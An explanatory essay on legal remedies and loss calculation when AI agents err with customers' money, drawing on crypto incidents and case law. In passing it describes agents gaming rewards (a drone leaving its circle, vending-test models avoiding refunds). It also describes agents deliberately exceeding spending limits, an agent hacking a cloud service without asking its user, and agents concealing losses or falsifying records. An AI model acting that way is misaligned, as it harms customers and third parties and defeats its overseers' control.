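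The attacker had already moved the $3.9 million to other blockchains, which a Flow rollback can't affect, so the plan could have harmed honest users without recovering the stolen money. Cryptonewz's *Flow Blockchain Plans Controversial Rollback to Undo $3.9M Hack* reported that the plan surprised Flow's partners. It also reported that Gabriel Shapiro, general counsel of the crypto firm Delphi Labs, warned that the plan risked pushing losses onto others. The price of Flow's token fell more than 40% after the attack and the announcement.

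Flow dropped the plan and restarted on 29 December with all legitimate transactions intact. According to Flow's account of the incident, it wanted to spare exchanges and bridges from having to reconcile their separate records with a rewritten ledger. Flow restricted addresses linked to the attacker so that the counterfeit tokens they held could not move until someone returned them to be destroyed. This was a much better solution, although it shows that Flow's operators can freeze an address when they choose to.

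A customer whose agent has sent $5,000 of ether to the wrong address cannot expect any network to rewrite its ledger for a loss that small. The DAO held a sizeable share of all ether, and the attack on Flow threatened the whole network.

### Bithumb's mistaken bitcoin

Exchanges have far more control over their own records. On 6 February 2026, Bithumb, a South Korean crypto exchange, meant to give away about 620,000 won (a little over $400) in a promotion. An employee entered the prizes in bitcoin instead of won, and Bithumb credited customers with 620,000 bitcoin, worth about $44 billion. No AI agent was involved, but one handling payments could easily make the same mistake.

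Reports disagree about how many people received the bitcoin. Reuters gives 695 customers and cites media reports that winners received at least 2,000 bitcoin each, but that would add up to at least 1.39 million bitcoin. *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (Lee, 2026) gives 249 people, which fits the total better.

Bithumb held only 40,000 to 50,000 bitcoin, according to Financial News' *Bithumb’s ‘60 Trillion Won Bitcoin’ Misallocation Incident* (2026). It could credit more than it held because an exchange balance is an entry in the company's database, and most trades never reach a blockchain. For the same reason, it could remove 618,212 of the mistakenly credited coins, or 99.7%, the same day.

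The speed of the response mattered. Bloomingbit's *Bithumb* shows that the company noticed the error after 20 minutes and took another 20 to finish blocking the affected accounts. South Korea's Financial Services Commission later ordered exchanges to compare their records with their actual holdings every five minutes (*Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges*, 2026). Three of the five big exchanges had been doing so only once a day.

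#### What the sellers had to return

Before the block took effect, 86 customers sold the other 1,788 coins. Bithumb replaced those coins from its own holdings, so the buyers did not have to give anything back. It also recovered most of what the sellers had received. By early the next morning it was still missing the equivalent of 125 bitcoin, about 13 billion won, according to Financial News' *Bithumb mobilizes to recover mistakenly paid Bitcoin* (2026). Customers had apparently withdrawn about 3 billion won to their bank accounts and spent the rest on other tokens.

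Bithumb contacted the sellers one by one. Kim (2026) reported that some refused to pay because the company had been negligent, and that Bithumb asked courts to freeze their accounts. These sellers had a weak legal position because a winner could hardly have believed that a prize of 2,000 bitcoin was real. The promotion had advertised prizes of 2,000 to 50,000 won, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bitcoin Cashed Out in a Rush After Error*.

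In March Bithumb sued four customers for a total of about 644 million won. 박 reports that the company has won three of the cases, and those judgments are final. The court is due to rule on the largest case, for about 430 million won, on 19 January 2027.

It was less clear whether sellers owed bitcoin or money. Lee Chan-jin, governor of South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service, said in February that recipients should in principle return the bitcoin itself, and that those who had sold were in a "disastrous situation", according to DigitalToday (2026). Someone who sold one bitcoin for 85 million won and then had to buy a replacement at 104 million would lose 19 million won.

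Lee suggested an exception for a customer who had checked with Bithumb whether the coins really came from the company. That resembles the rule in the Citibank case, where the managers lost partly because they had not asked. It also seems fair that a seller who asked in good faith should owe only the sale proceeds, while one who rushed to sell coins obviously sent by mistake should bear any later rise in price.

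Bithumb's lawsuits claimed sums in won, but South Korean courts can also order the return of tokens. 홍 (2026), in *빗썸 '비트코인 오지급' 1심 승소...법조계 "가상자산, 부당이득 반환 대상 재확인*, describes a case brought by Bybit, another exchange, which mistakenly credited a customer with 15.3 million USDT in 2023. In February 2026, a court in Seoul ordered the customer to return the 1.74 million USDT still missing. Because USDT tracks the dollar, returning the tokens cost about the same as repaying their original value.

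#### Paying more than the loss

The sales pushed down the price of bitcoin on Bithumb, and other customers panicked and sold at the low price. Bithumb promised anyone who sold between 7:30 and 7:45 p.m. the full difference between their sale price and a reference price, plus 10% of that difference, DigitalToday reported. Everyone using the service at the time also got 20,000 won (about $14). Bithumb first estimated customers' losses at around 1 billion won, but by June it had paid about 2.5 billion, according to Lee.

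Suppose a customer sold a tenth of a bitcoin for 8.5 million won when the reference price would have brought 10 million. The immediate loss is 1.5 million won, and Bithumb would pay 1.65 million, or 150,000 won more than the loss. The customer would then have 10.15 million won. But if bitcoin had risen 4% by the time the money arrived, buying back the same amount would cost 10.4 million won, leaving the customer 250,000 won short.

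## Choosing between refund, counterfactual loss and surrender of gains

Bithumb paid customers who had sold in a panic more than they had lost that day, but some could still have ended up with less bitcoin than they had before. Whether such a payment is generous depends on the position it is meant to restore, and courts aim for different positions depending on the kind of claim.

### What each kind of claim restores

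Suppose an operator's agent tells a customer that a fund guarantees a return of 10% a year. The customer moves $10,000 into it from a savings account that pays 4%. There is no guarantee, and a year later the investment is worth $9,000. The fund has also paid the operator a $700 commission that the customer knew nothing about.

| Basis of the claim | Position it restores | Sum owed |
|---|---|---|
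| Contract: the operator promised the 10% | The customer has the promised $11,000 | $2,000 |
| Tort: the operator carelessly gave wrong information | The customer has $10,400 in savings | $1,400 |
| Loyalty: the operator secretly profited | The operator no longer has the commission | $700 |

A nominal refund would bring the customer back to $10,000, which costs the operator $1,000.

Tort law covers civil wrongs other than broken contracts. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) describes tort law's usual aim as returning the victim to the condition they would have been in "but for" the wrong. The paper contrasts this with surrender of gains, which leaves the wrongdoer no better off than they would have been without the wrong.

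People who have agreed to put somebody else's interests first, such as trustees and investment advisers, owe that person a duty of loyalty. A court can order them to restore what the other person lost or to give up what they gained. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a trust's solicitor and a member of the family bought shares using information they had obtained while acting for the trust. The House of Lords made them hand over their profits, less payment for their work, even though they acted honestly and the trust made money too. A customer who could claim either the loss or the profit normally has to choose, and in the example would choose the $1,400. A company that only supplies software for customers to run may owe no duty of loyalty.

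Few operators promise an investment return. If an operator promises only reasonable care, contract and tort damages are both based on where a careful agent would have left the customer, so the two claims often produce the same figure.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how easily the position a customer was promised can be confused with the position the customer would have been in without the wrong. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot said that Moffatt could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket, even after travelling. According to another page on the airline's website, customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, and Air Canada refused the discount.

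The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

The claim was in tort, for negligent misrepresentation, so Rivers set out to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in if the chatbot had not given the wrong information. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare, which means Moffatt would have stayed at home and kept the money. But Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between the full fare and the bereavement fare, which put Moffatt where they would have been if the chatbot's answer had been true. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

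The award looks a little generous as a tort measure. Moffatt got the flights, so the loss was the price paid minus what the flights were worth to them. They were willing to pay the reduced fare but not the full one, so the flights were worth something in between, and the loss was at most the difference between the two fares, which Rivers awarded.

A better justification, which Rivers did not give, is that a correct answer from the chatbot would have told Moffatt to apply before flying. They would probably have done so and paid the reduced fare, in which case the tort measure would give the same sum as putting them in the promised position. The result depends on whether the actual outcome is compared with receiving no answer or receiving a correct one.

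Air Canada could have shown what the bereavement fare was but produced no evidence. Rivers assumed that the evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of about C$380 each way before taxes and charges. An operator that fails to produce its records may also have to accept a customer's figures.

The tribunal also made two addition errors. The tickets cost C$1,640.36 in total, C$10 more than it calculated, and the reduced outbound ticket would have cost C$10 less than it calculated. Moffatt should have received C$670.88 under the tribunal's own method.

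### Losses caused by a falling market

Wrong information can lead someone into a loss that has little to do with the error. The leading English case is *South Australia Asset Management Corporation v York Montague* (1996), usually called SAAMCO. Lenders relied on careless property valuations, and the market then fell. They would not have made the loans if the valuations had been competent, so a simple counterfactual measure would have made the valuers liable for the lenders' whole loss from the fall.

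The House of Lords capped the valuers' liability at the amount of their overvaluation. Suppose a valuer says a building is worth £1 million when the correct valuation is £800,000. A bank lends £900,000 on it, the borrower defaults, and the building sells for £500,000 after the market has fallen. The bank loses £400,000, but the valuer owes only £200,000. A valuer who had agreed to advise on whether to make the loan would have owed the full £400,000, according to The Lawyer's *The top 10 cases of 1996*.

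Lord Hoffmann explained the limit with an example quoted in *Limits of Damages for Negligent Valuations*. A doctor carelessly tells a mountaineer with a bad knee that the knee is fit. The mountaineer goes on an expedition they would otherwise have skipped and suffers an ordinary climbing injury unrelated to the knee. The doctor isn't liable, because the injury would have happened even if the knee had been healthy.

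The same reasoning applies to an AI research assistant that reports a fund's charge as 0.2% a year when it is really 1%. Suppose a customer invests $10,000 and the fund falls 30% along with the rest of the market. The operator would probably owe only the extra charges, about $80 a year, because the $3,000 fall would have happened even if the assistant had reported the charge correctly.

The line between information and advice proved hard to draw. In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021), the UK Supreme Court told courts to look at the purpose of the advice. Grant Thornton, an accounting firm, had wrongly told a small mutual lender that it could use "hedge accounting", which hid large swings in the value of its interest-rate swaps, contracts that lenders use to protect against changes in borrowing costs. When Grant Thornton discovered the error in 2013, the lender had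 to restate its accounts and no longer had enough capital to satisfy its regulator. It paid more than £32 million to end the swaps early.

The lower courts had refused to make Grant Thornton pay that cost. The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed them because the advice was meant to show the lender whether its business plan would work under the capital rules, and the loss came from the risk that it would not. The court then halved the damages because the lender had used swaps too ambitiously.

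The majority treated Hoffmann's question, whether the loss would have happened if the advice had been correct, only as a cross-check. George Leggatt, who agreed with the result, thought the question still worked if judges chose the right assumption. Grant Thornton's advice implied that the swaps offset changes in the value of the mortgages. If the swaps had done that, the lender would not have lost the money.

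Calling an agent's output "information only" won't necessarily protect the operator. An operator that sells an agent as a way to keep losses below 5% will have trouble arguing that it isn't responsible for a 30% fall.

### How accurate a nominal refund is

A nominal refund doesn't require evidence about what the customer would have done. If an agent buys the wrong shirt, refunding the price also matches the customer's loss, since they would otherwise have had the money.

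Refunds are less accurate when the agent has lost an asset. Suppose an agent sells 100 of a customer's shares at $50 without permission and sends the money to a thief. A refund would be $5,000. If the price has since risen to $60, the customer needs another $1,000 to buy the shares back. If it has fallen to $40, the customer can buy them back and end up $1,000 better off than if the agent had done nothing.

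The faster a refund is paid, the closer it is likely to be to the counterfactual loss. If a share typically moves 1% in a day and its daily moves are unrelated, its price will typically have moved about 5% after 25 trading days, because the typical change grows with the square root of the time. On $5,000, that is $50 after one day and $250 after 25. A same-day refund may be close enough that arguing over the exact loss would cost more than it recovered. After several months, a refund could be far too high or too low.

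Whether the operator returns shares or money should also be fixed in advance. If the operator could choose after seeing the new price, it would return money if the price had risen and shares if it had fallen.

### Choosing the comparison

The counterfactual measure is the most accurate in principle, but it depends on events that never happened. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned a common philosophical account of harm into a formula. On this account, an action harms somebody if they would have been better off without it. For money, the formula can be written as:

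harm = average of max(0, value under the default action − actual value)

The default action is the one the agent's action is compared with. The average covers the ways the default might have turned out, given what is known. The "max" means cases where the agent left the customer better off count as zero.

In one example, an AI assistant multiplies a woman's investment by 20. If the original investment would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000, so the assistant caused $1,900 of the loss and the market caused the other $100.

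The average is useful when nobody knows what the customer would have done. Suppose an agent wrongly sold shares for $5,000 that are now worth $6,000. If there is a 70% chance that the customer would have kept the shares and a 30% chance that they would have sold at $5,000 anyway, the formula gives a loss of $700. An English court would normally decide what the customer would more likely than not have done, and award the full $1,000.

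#### No action or a careful agent

Richens and colleagues think we can't say whether an action was harmful until someone specifies the default to compare it with, and they offer no general rule for choosing that default. If a patient dies after a doctor fails to give the standard treatment, the natural default is giving the treatment. But if a passer-by with no duty to the patient does nothing, the natural default is doing nothing, so the passer-by has failed to help but has not caused harm.

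An agent's instructions can settle the choice in much the same way. If the customer told it not to trade, the comparison is with no trade. If the customer told it to invest, the comparison should be with what a careful agent would have done.

Suppose a customer gives an agent $10,000 to build a diversified portfolio, and it puts everything into one company. The investment falls to $4,000. The loss is $6,000 compared with leaving the money in cash. But the customer wanted to invest. If a diversified portfolio had risen 10%, a careful agent would have produced $11,000, so the loss would be $7,000. If such a portfolio had fallen 20%, to $8,000, the loss would be $4,000.

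The careful-agent comparison is fairer because the customer accepted market risk but not a bet on one company. It also excludes losses from the general market fall, much as SAAMCO does. But many portfolios count as diversified, and each side will pick the one that suits its case. Naming a comparison fund in the mandate before the agent starts would avoid most of that argument.

#### A loss that would have happened anyway

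The simple counterfactual gives an odd result when somebody else would have caused the same loss. Suppose an agent wrongly spends $1,000, and an hour later a thief empties the account. Without the agent's mistake, the thief would have taken that $1,000 too, so the customer would be no better off.

Richens and colleagues discuss a similar puzzle, in which Alice robs Bob of $1 and thereby stops Eve from robbing him of $2. Bob ends up $1 better off than if Alice had not robbed him. They distinguish the total effect of Alice's robbery from its direct effect, which leaves out how it changed Eve's behavior. On the direct measure, Alice has cost Bob $1.

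The direct measure also works better in the agent's case. The thief owes only the money they took, so if the operator owed nothing for the mistake, the customer would have no claim against anyone for the $1,000.

### When surrender of gains fits

Suppose an operator's agent borrows $10,000 from a customer's account overnight, makes $400 by trading it for the operator, and returns the $10,000 in the morning. At 4% a year, the customer has lost about a dollar of interest. If the operator owed only that dollar, it would have an incentive to do this again. Making it hand over the $400 removes that incentive.

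*What Do We Remedy?* (Cornell, 2020) discusses a real case of this kind, *Olwell v. Nye & Nissen* (1946). An egg-packing company near Seattle took Olwell's egg-washing machine out of storage and used it for years without permission. The company argued that it owed only a fair rent. The Washington Supreme Court instead based the award on the wages the company had saved by not washing eggs by hand. It reduced the trial judge's award of $10 a week to $25 a month because Olwell had asked for only that much.

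The legal philosopher Ernest Weinrib objected that Olwell had a right to the machine but no right to have the company wash its eggs by hand, so the award should have been the machine's rental value. Cornell replies that the appropriate kind of remedy can depend on what happened after the violation as well as on which right was violated. Cornell's view fits the overnight loan. Before the trade, nobody could have said whether interest or profit would be the better measure, because there might have been no profit.

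But if the operator had lost money on the trade and still returned the $10,000, it would have no gain to surrender, even though it had put the customer's money at the same risk. Surrender of gains is also useless for most honest mistakes, because nobody on the operator's side gains from them. Lemley and Casey make the same point about a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian, since the owner hasn't profited from the collision.

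Surrender of gains suits cases where the operator used a customer's money for itself, took secret commissions, or earned extra fees from trades the customer had prohibited. If the customer lost more than the operator gained, the customer should be able to claim the loss instead.

### Keeping the trades that rose and rejecting the ones that fell

A customer whose agent has made an unauthorized trade can usually reject it or adopt it. Adopting it, which lawyers call ratification, makes the trade binding as if the customer had ordered it. But the customer may be tempted to wait and see what the price does before choosing.

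Suppose an agent buys 100 shares at $50 without permission, and in a month the price is equally likely to be $60 or $40. A customer who can wait until then to decide will keep the shares if they rise, gaining $1,000, and reject them if they fall, losing nothing. Waiting is worth an average of $500 to the customer, at the operator's expense.

Contracts can create the same problem. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and a group of lawyers, considers a company whose agents buy goods and whose staff review the purchases once a week. The company could negotiate a right to undo any purchase within a week. This is reasonable for office chairs, whose price hardly changes in that time, but a seller of shares would want to be paid for the risk that the price falls and the company undoes the purchase.

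The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law on people who act for others, limits adoption in several ways:

- The customer must adopt the whole transaction, so they cannot keep the shares and refuse to pay the commission.
- Adoption does not bind a customer who was unaware of important facts, such as one who approved a trade because the agent had lied about it.
- It is too late to adopt a trade once circumstances have changed so much that doing so would be unfair to the other party.

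A customer's silence can also count as adopting the transaction, as it does in brokerage disputes. These rules concern human agents, because software cannot legally be an agent in this sense. Courts would still have good reason to apply similar limits to AI agents, since customers would be just as tempted to wait before objecting.

#### Many trades from one fault

The limits work less well when an agent makes a series of trades. Suppose it places 40 unauthorized trades in one night, of which 25 gain a total of $3,000 and 15 lose a total of $5,000. A customer who acts promptly the next morning could try to adopt the profitable trades and reject the losing ones, claiming $5,000 when the account is down by only $2,000. The harm formula has the same ambiguity, because it gives $5,000 if applied to each trade separately and $2,000 if applied to the whole night.

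English trust law offers a way to choose between these measures. A trustee normally cannot use the gain from one breach of duty to reduce what they owe for another, because the gain already belongs to the beneficiaries. In *Bartlett v Barclays Bank Trust Co* (1980), a company that the trust controlled had speculated on two property developments. But the judge let the bank, as trustee, set the profit on one against the loss on the other because both came from the same policy.

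Forty trades from one faulty strategy seem similar, so $2,000 is probably the right figure. The operator should not offset the loss with gains from trades the customer had authorized or from an unrelated mistake months earlier.

### When the wrongdoer is a machine

Some remedies go beyond repairing the loss, to discourage bad behavior or express disapproval of it. Lemley and Casey think compensation is the easiest part of the law to apply to machines, because it focuses on the victim. Discouraging a machine is harder. The threat of losing all their gains may affect people psychologically in a way it doesn't affect software. A program that maximizes profit would respond to that threat as it would to damages large enough to make the conduct unprofitable, and either penalty works only if the program's calculations include it.

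The right penalty also depends on the chance of getting caught. If only one in four cases of misconduct comes to light, and each causes $1,000 of harm, the penalty for each detected case has to be $4,000 for the expected penalty to match the harm. Lemley and Casey think this approach, which can seem unfair when applied to people, may suit machines well. But someone would have to estimate how many cases go undetected.

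In one reported case, engineers wanted a drone to fly toward the center of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, they switched it off and carried it back inside, so it learned that leaving was a quick way to reach the center. An agent might similarly learn to lose money if its operator refilled its account after every loss. Subtracting refunds from the agent's score could lead it to avoid paying them, as models in Andon Labs' vending tests did when refunds lowered their balances. It would be better to subtract the harm itself from the agent's score, whether or not the customer gets a refund.

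Lemley and Casey are skeptical about punishing machines to express disapproval, which they compare to kicking a puppy that cannot understand why it is being hurt. They want the law to concentrate on making somebody pay the costs. They are less consistent about surrender of gains. They first say it may be useful for conduct that society wants to stop completely, but later include it among the psychological penalties that should play a smaller role. The first view is more convincing for agents that handle money, because the company that runs the agent does care about losing its profits.

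#### Whether the agent's intent should change the sum

Suppose two agents each lose a customer $2,000 by exceeding a spending limit. One misread the limit, while the other wrote in its reasoning that it knew the limit and would ignore it. Both customers lost the same amount, so they should get the same compensation. Paying the second customer more would not punish the agent, which owns nothing, and the operator or somebody else would have to provide the extra money.

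It would also require a court to decide what the agent intended. IMDA warns that an agent's written reasoning may not accurately record how it reached a decision. When an agent follows instructions, a court can look at the intention of whoever gave them, but there may be no relevant human intention if the agent departs from them.

In one of IMDA's examples, a user called Alice tells her agent to sign her up for a popular class at midnight. She has also told it to ask before doing anything with serious consequences. The cloud service that stores the file with her details is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it. Its reasoning shows that it would normally have asked Alice, but it decided that she was asleep and the class might fill up. The break-in causes further disruption and exposes other people's files, and some of those people lose money through identity theft.

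Members of the group thought this could happen even if everyone involved had taken reasonable care. Some favored strict liability, which makes a defendant pay without proof of fault, because victims would not have to trace the fault through several companies. Others worried about unlimited claims, and the paper mentions possibly capping compensation or limiting strict liability to high-risk uses. Victims whose losses exceeded a cap would not be fully compensated.

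A careless company may owe just as much when its agent's misconduct is unusual. In negligence, it is generally enough that the type of harm was foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted how it would happen. A company that runs a trading agent can foresee that the agent might lose people money, though it may not foresee that the agent will steal from other users.

Misconduct should still affect the sum when it changes the facts or reveals wrongdoing by a person. If an agent hides a loss for a month, the claim should include any further loss caused by the concealment. If it falsifies its records, a court could resolve the remaining doubts in the customer's favor, as Rivers did with the bereavement fare. If managers knew that the agent was breaking its limits and left it running because it earned fees, the customer may be able to claim those fees. An American court might also add punitive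 damages, but it would be judging the managers' intentions instead of the agent's.

### Purely financial loss under EU product law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It covers software, including AI systems, placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A customer would not have to prove what the agent or its makers intended, but the directive does not cover most losses from an agent's trades and payments.

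The directive compensates individuals, but not companies, for three types of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for work

The European Union states in its introduction to the directive that "pure economic loss", meaning lost money without any injury or damage to property or data, should not by itself trigger liability. An agent that loses €10,000 on a prohibited trade has caused this kind of loss. If an agent deletes a family's photographs, the manufacturer may have to pay to recover them, though it may owe nothing if the family has a backup.

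Cryptocurrency could make this distinction hard to apply. Suppose an agent deletes the only copy of the secret key to a customer's personal wallet, so nobody can ever move the €10,000 of tokens in it. The agent has destroyed data, and the directive covers all material losses that result, so the customer could argue that the manufacturer owes the €10,000. If the agent had sent the same tokens to a stranger, the customer would probably have no claim under the directive. The rules are too new for courts to have tested this argument.

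The classification matters because a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability under the directive, whereas a contract may cap an ordinary claim for a bad trade at an amount based on the customer's fees. The directive still allows customers to sue under national contract or negligence law, and each country keeps its own rules for calculating compensation.

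## Calculating what an investor is owed

The counterfactual measure usually suits an investment loss, because prices keep moving while people work out what happened. The basic formula is:

loss = value the account would have had without the error − value it has now

Both values must use prices from the same date. Otherwise the answer includes some market movement that has nothing to do with the error.

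Suppose a customer tells an agent to put $100,000 into an index fund at $50 a unit, which would buy 2,000 units. The agent buys something else. When the customer finds out, the agent's purchase is worth $70,000, and the customer sells it and keeps the cash. A nominal refund would pay the missing $30,000, but the counterfactual loss depends on what the 2,000 units would be worth by then.

| Date | Fund price | Value of 2,000 units | Loss |
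|---|---|---|---|
| Order | $50 | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Discovery | $55 | $110,000 | $40,000 |
| Later peak | $60 | $120,000 | $50,000 |
| Payment | $52 | $104,000 | $34,000 |

If the operator pays $40,000 on the day of discovery, the customer can add it to the $70,000 and buy 2,000 units. If the fund had fallen to $40 a unit by then, the loss would be only $10,000, and a nominal refund would overpay by $20,000. If it had fallen below $35, the mistake would have saved the customer money.

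The later rows also depend on what the customer did with the cash. The customer could have put the $70,000 into the fund at $55, buying about 1,273 units that would have been worth about $76,400 at the $60 peak. The loss would then have been about $43,600 instead of $50,000. An operator could argue that the customer should bear the other $6,400 or so, since reasonable steps after discovery would have avoided it.

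### Which day's price to use

Several rules compete to set the valuation date:

- the day of the error
- the day the customer discovered it
- the end of a reasonable time for buying a replacement
- the day within that time when the price was highest
- the day of judgment or payment

The price on the day of the error works well for goods whose price changes little in a month. For shares, the US Supreme Court chose a more generous rule in *Galigher v. Jones* (1889). A stockbroker had failed to buy some shares a customer ordered and had sold others without permission, and an AI agent can easily make both mistakes. An old English rule would have given the customer the highest price reached before the trial. The court thought this too harsh on the broker, because a trial might be years away, so it used the highest price reached within a reasonable time for buying replacements.

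The Second Circuit's *Schultz v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (1983) refined that rule. Burton Schultz's broker had sold the contracts in two of his pork belly futures positions, allegedly without permission. A hearing officer awarded Schultz $3,436.60, the account balance before the losses on those positions. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures markets, then dismissed the claim. It reasoned that the sale had not caused the loss, because prices had already fallen, and that Schultz could have benefited from any later rise by buying the contracts back.

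The Second Circuit disagreed that investors must buy back the contracts to keep their claim. If the price jumps the day after a wrongful sale and then falls for weeks, an investor who still held the contracts might have sold them near the top. Requiring that investor to buy into a falling market would make little sense. The time needed to buy a replacement only determines the period over which the court looks for the highest price. The case went back to the CFTC, which first had to decide whether the broker had broken the law.

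The court also excluded any peak before the customer learned of the error, because a customer who had wanted to sell at that peak would have tried to and discovered that the investment was gone. The customer therefore gets either the investment's value on the day of the wrong or its highest value between learning of the error and the end of the reasonable time, whichever is higher.

When an agent has wrongly sold an investor's asset, the sale proceeds must be subtracted from the asset's value. In *Letson v. Dean Witter Reynolds, Inc.* (1982), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California measured the loss as the difference between the sale price and the highest price in the relevant period. If an agent wrongly sells 100 shares at $50 and they peak at $58 soon after the customer finds out, the loss is $800.

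#### How long is reasonable

In the index-fund example, a $60 peak ten days after discovery might well count, making the loss $50,000, but a peak three months later almost certainly would not. The Second Circuit cited an earlier case in which investors sold shares because of a misleading press release. The court in that case allowed between 9 and 17 days after they learned the truth.

A customer can now replace an index fund in minutes, so operators will argue for a much shorter period. But customers need time to understand the records and find the money. The customer with $70,000 could replace only part of the holding before the operator paid. A customer may also have no safe way to trade. In a case before the CFTC, James Ahlstedt argued that he had stayed out of the market because the people who had wrongly closed his positions might do it again. A customer whose only trading account is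 controlled by the faulty agent has a similar excuse, at least until they can open another.

The period can also end early. The Second Circuit described a case in which an investor decided to stay out of the market after a broker closed his positions, and the court measured his loss using the price on the day he decided this.

#### Whether the highest price is too generous

The highest-price rule tends to pay customers more than they would have made, because hardly anyone sells at the very top. Suppose a fund typically moves 1% a day in either direction, and each day's move is independent of the others. On average, its highest closing price over the next ten trading days will be about 2% above the starting price. On 2,000 units at $55, the rule adds roughly $2,200. For a token that moves 4% a day, it would add nearly $9,000.

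The rule can also overpay when prices fall. If the index fund had dropped to $40, a court applying the rule would still use the $100,000 value from the day of the error and award the customer $30,000 for a $10,000 loss.

If a customer meant to hold an index fund for years, the price on the first day they could reasonably have bought a replacement is more accurate than the highest price. The highest price is easier to defend when the customer traded often and might have sold at that price, or when the operator delayed telling them.

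The advantage of valuing the fund on the day of payment is that the customer receives enough to buy the 2,000 units that day, so the operator could hand over 2,000 units in exchange for the $70,000 instead. But while the dispute lasts, the customer is protected from any fall in the fund's price and the operator pays for any rise, so this method is best used when payment comes quickly.

### Fees, tax and interest

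The formula should include income and costs for both the intended investment and the wrong one. Suppose the fund would have paid $600 in dividends by the day of discovery, and the wrong investment paid $200 that isn't included in the $70,000. The customer also paid $50 from another account to sell the wrong investment. The loss is then $110,600 − $70,200 + $50, or $40,450. An index fund's annual charge normally comes out of its unit price, so subtracting it separately would count it twice.

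Tax is harder because it depends on the customer. In a taxable American account, selling the wrong investment for $30,000 less than it cost creates a loss that the customer may be able to set against other gains. At a tax rate of 15%, that could save $4,500. Subtracting this saving from the compensation could leave the customer short, because the compensation may also be taxed. In *Randall v. Loftsgaarden* (1986), the US Supreme Court refused to reduce investors' refunds by the tax benefits they had received from a failed tax shelter, partly because the refunds could be taxable too. Unless the parties calculate both the tax saved and the tax owed, leaving tax out is fairer. If the loss was in a retirement account, the operator should try to pay the money back into that account, since the customer could otherwise lose the account's tax advantages.

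Interest compensates the customer for the time between the valuation date and payment. If the operator owes $40,000 as of the discovery date and pays nine months later, simple interest at 6% adds $1,800. If the parties instead use the fund's price on the payment date, adding interest from discovery would pay the customer twice for the same nine months.

In the Second Circuit's *Rolf v. Blyth, Eastman Dillon & Co.* (1980) and later cases that cite it, interest for the period before judgment depends on fairness. A wrongdoer may have to pay it even if it made no profit, which is the usual situation when an agent makes an honest mistake.

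### When the customer did not name an investment

The index-fund example is easy because the customer ordered a specific fund. If the customer had only said to invest sensibly, somebody would have to choose an investment for comparison.

David Rolf sued a brokerage firm whose employee had helped an investment adviser defraud him. The Second Circuit's formula adjusts the portfolio's starting value by the percentage change in a suitable market index, then subtracts its final value. Suppose a portfolio starts at $100,000 and ends at $50,000 while the index falls 20%. Without the wrongdoing it would have been worth $80,000, so the loss is $30,000. Reducing the $50,000 fall by 20% instead would give $40,000, which would wrongly charge the broker for $10,000 of the market decline.

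The formula also works when the market rises. If the index gains 20% while a $100,000 portfolio falls to $90,000, the customer has lost $30,000, even though the account is down by only $10,000. Aidikoff, Uhl and colleagues defend the method for both rising and falling markets in *Market Adjusted Damages in the FINRA Forum* (2014). They represent investors, who gain most from it when prices have risen, but it is equally useful to brokers after a crash.

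Deposits made at different times need separate calculations. Suppose a customer invests $50,000, adds another $50,000 after the index has risen 10%, and the index then rises 10% more. The first deposit would have grown to $60,500 and the second to $55,000, for a total of $115,500. Applying the index's full 21% rise to $100,000 would overstate this by $5,500.

#### Choosing an index

In *Miley v. Oppenheimer & Co.* (1981), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a case of churning, which means trading a customer's account too often to earn commissions. It allowed the customer to recover both the excess commissions and the portfolio's decline beyond what the market would explain. Judges could use a broad index such as the S&P 500 to estimate the market's effect, unless the portfolio was specialized or someone showed that another method was more accurate.

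A claim for excess commissions can overlap with a claim for the account's lost value. Suppose an agent runs up $8,000 in commissions where $1,000 would have been reasonable, the market is flat, and a $100,000 account falls to $85,000 after commissions. With reasonable commissions, the account would have held $99,000, so the total loss is $14,000. That figure already includes the $7,000 in excess commissions, so adding the $7,000 to it would count it twice.

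Other courts have been less willing to assume that a customer would have matched the market. FindLaw's *S & P Index Too Speculative To Prove Lost Profits* describes a New York federal court's ruling that an investor could not use the S&P 500 to calculate the profits lost through bad advice. This objection is sound if the customer had never shown interest in a broad spread of American shares but weak if they had asked for one, so their earlier investments and written instructions matter a great deal.

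A competently managed account can be a better guide than an index to what an investor should have earned. If an operator has 200 customers who gave the same instruction on the same day, and 180 of their agents worked properly, the median return on those 180 accounts is a good estimate of what the other 20 should have earned. It reflects the fees, trading times and degree of caution that the 20 accounts would have had.

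### Running the agent again without the error

Some instructions give an agent so much freedom that no index or similar account exists. A customer might tell it to trade technology shares on the day's news and never put more than $10,000 into one company. If the agent misreads the limit and loses money, the operator can estimate what it would otherwise have done by running it again:

1. Restore the account, the agent's memory and the customer's messages to their state just before the error.
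2. Correct the error and change nothing else.
3. Run the same version of the model in a simulated account, giving it the news and prices in the order they originally appeared.
4. Repeat this many times and value every result on the same date.

The reruns are necessary because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent can make different trades from the same information. Suppose the customer started with $100,000 and now has $70,000, and ten reruns end at $96,000, $99,000, $101,000, $103,000, $104,000, $106,000, $108,000, $110,000, $113,000 and $120,000. The reruns average $106,000, so the customer's loss averages $36,000 and ranges from $26,000 to $50,000.

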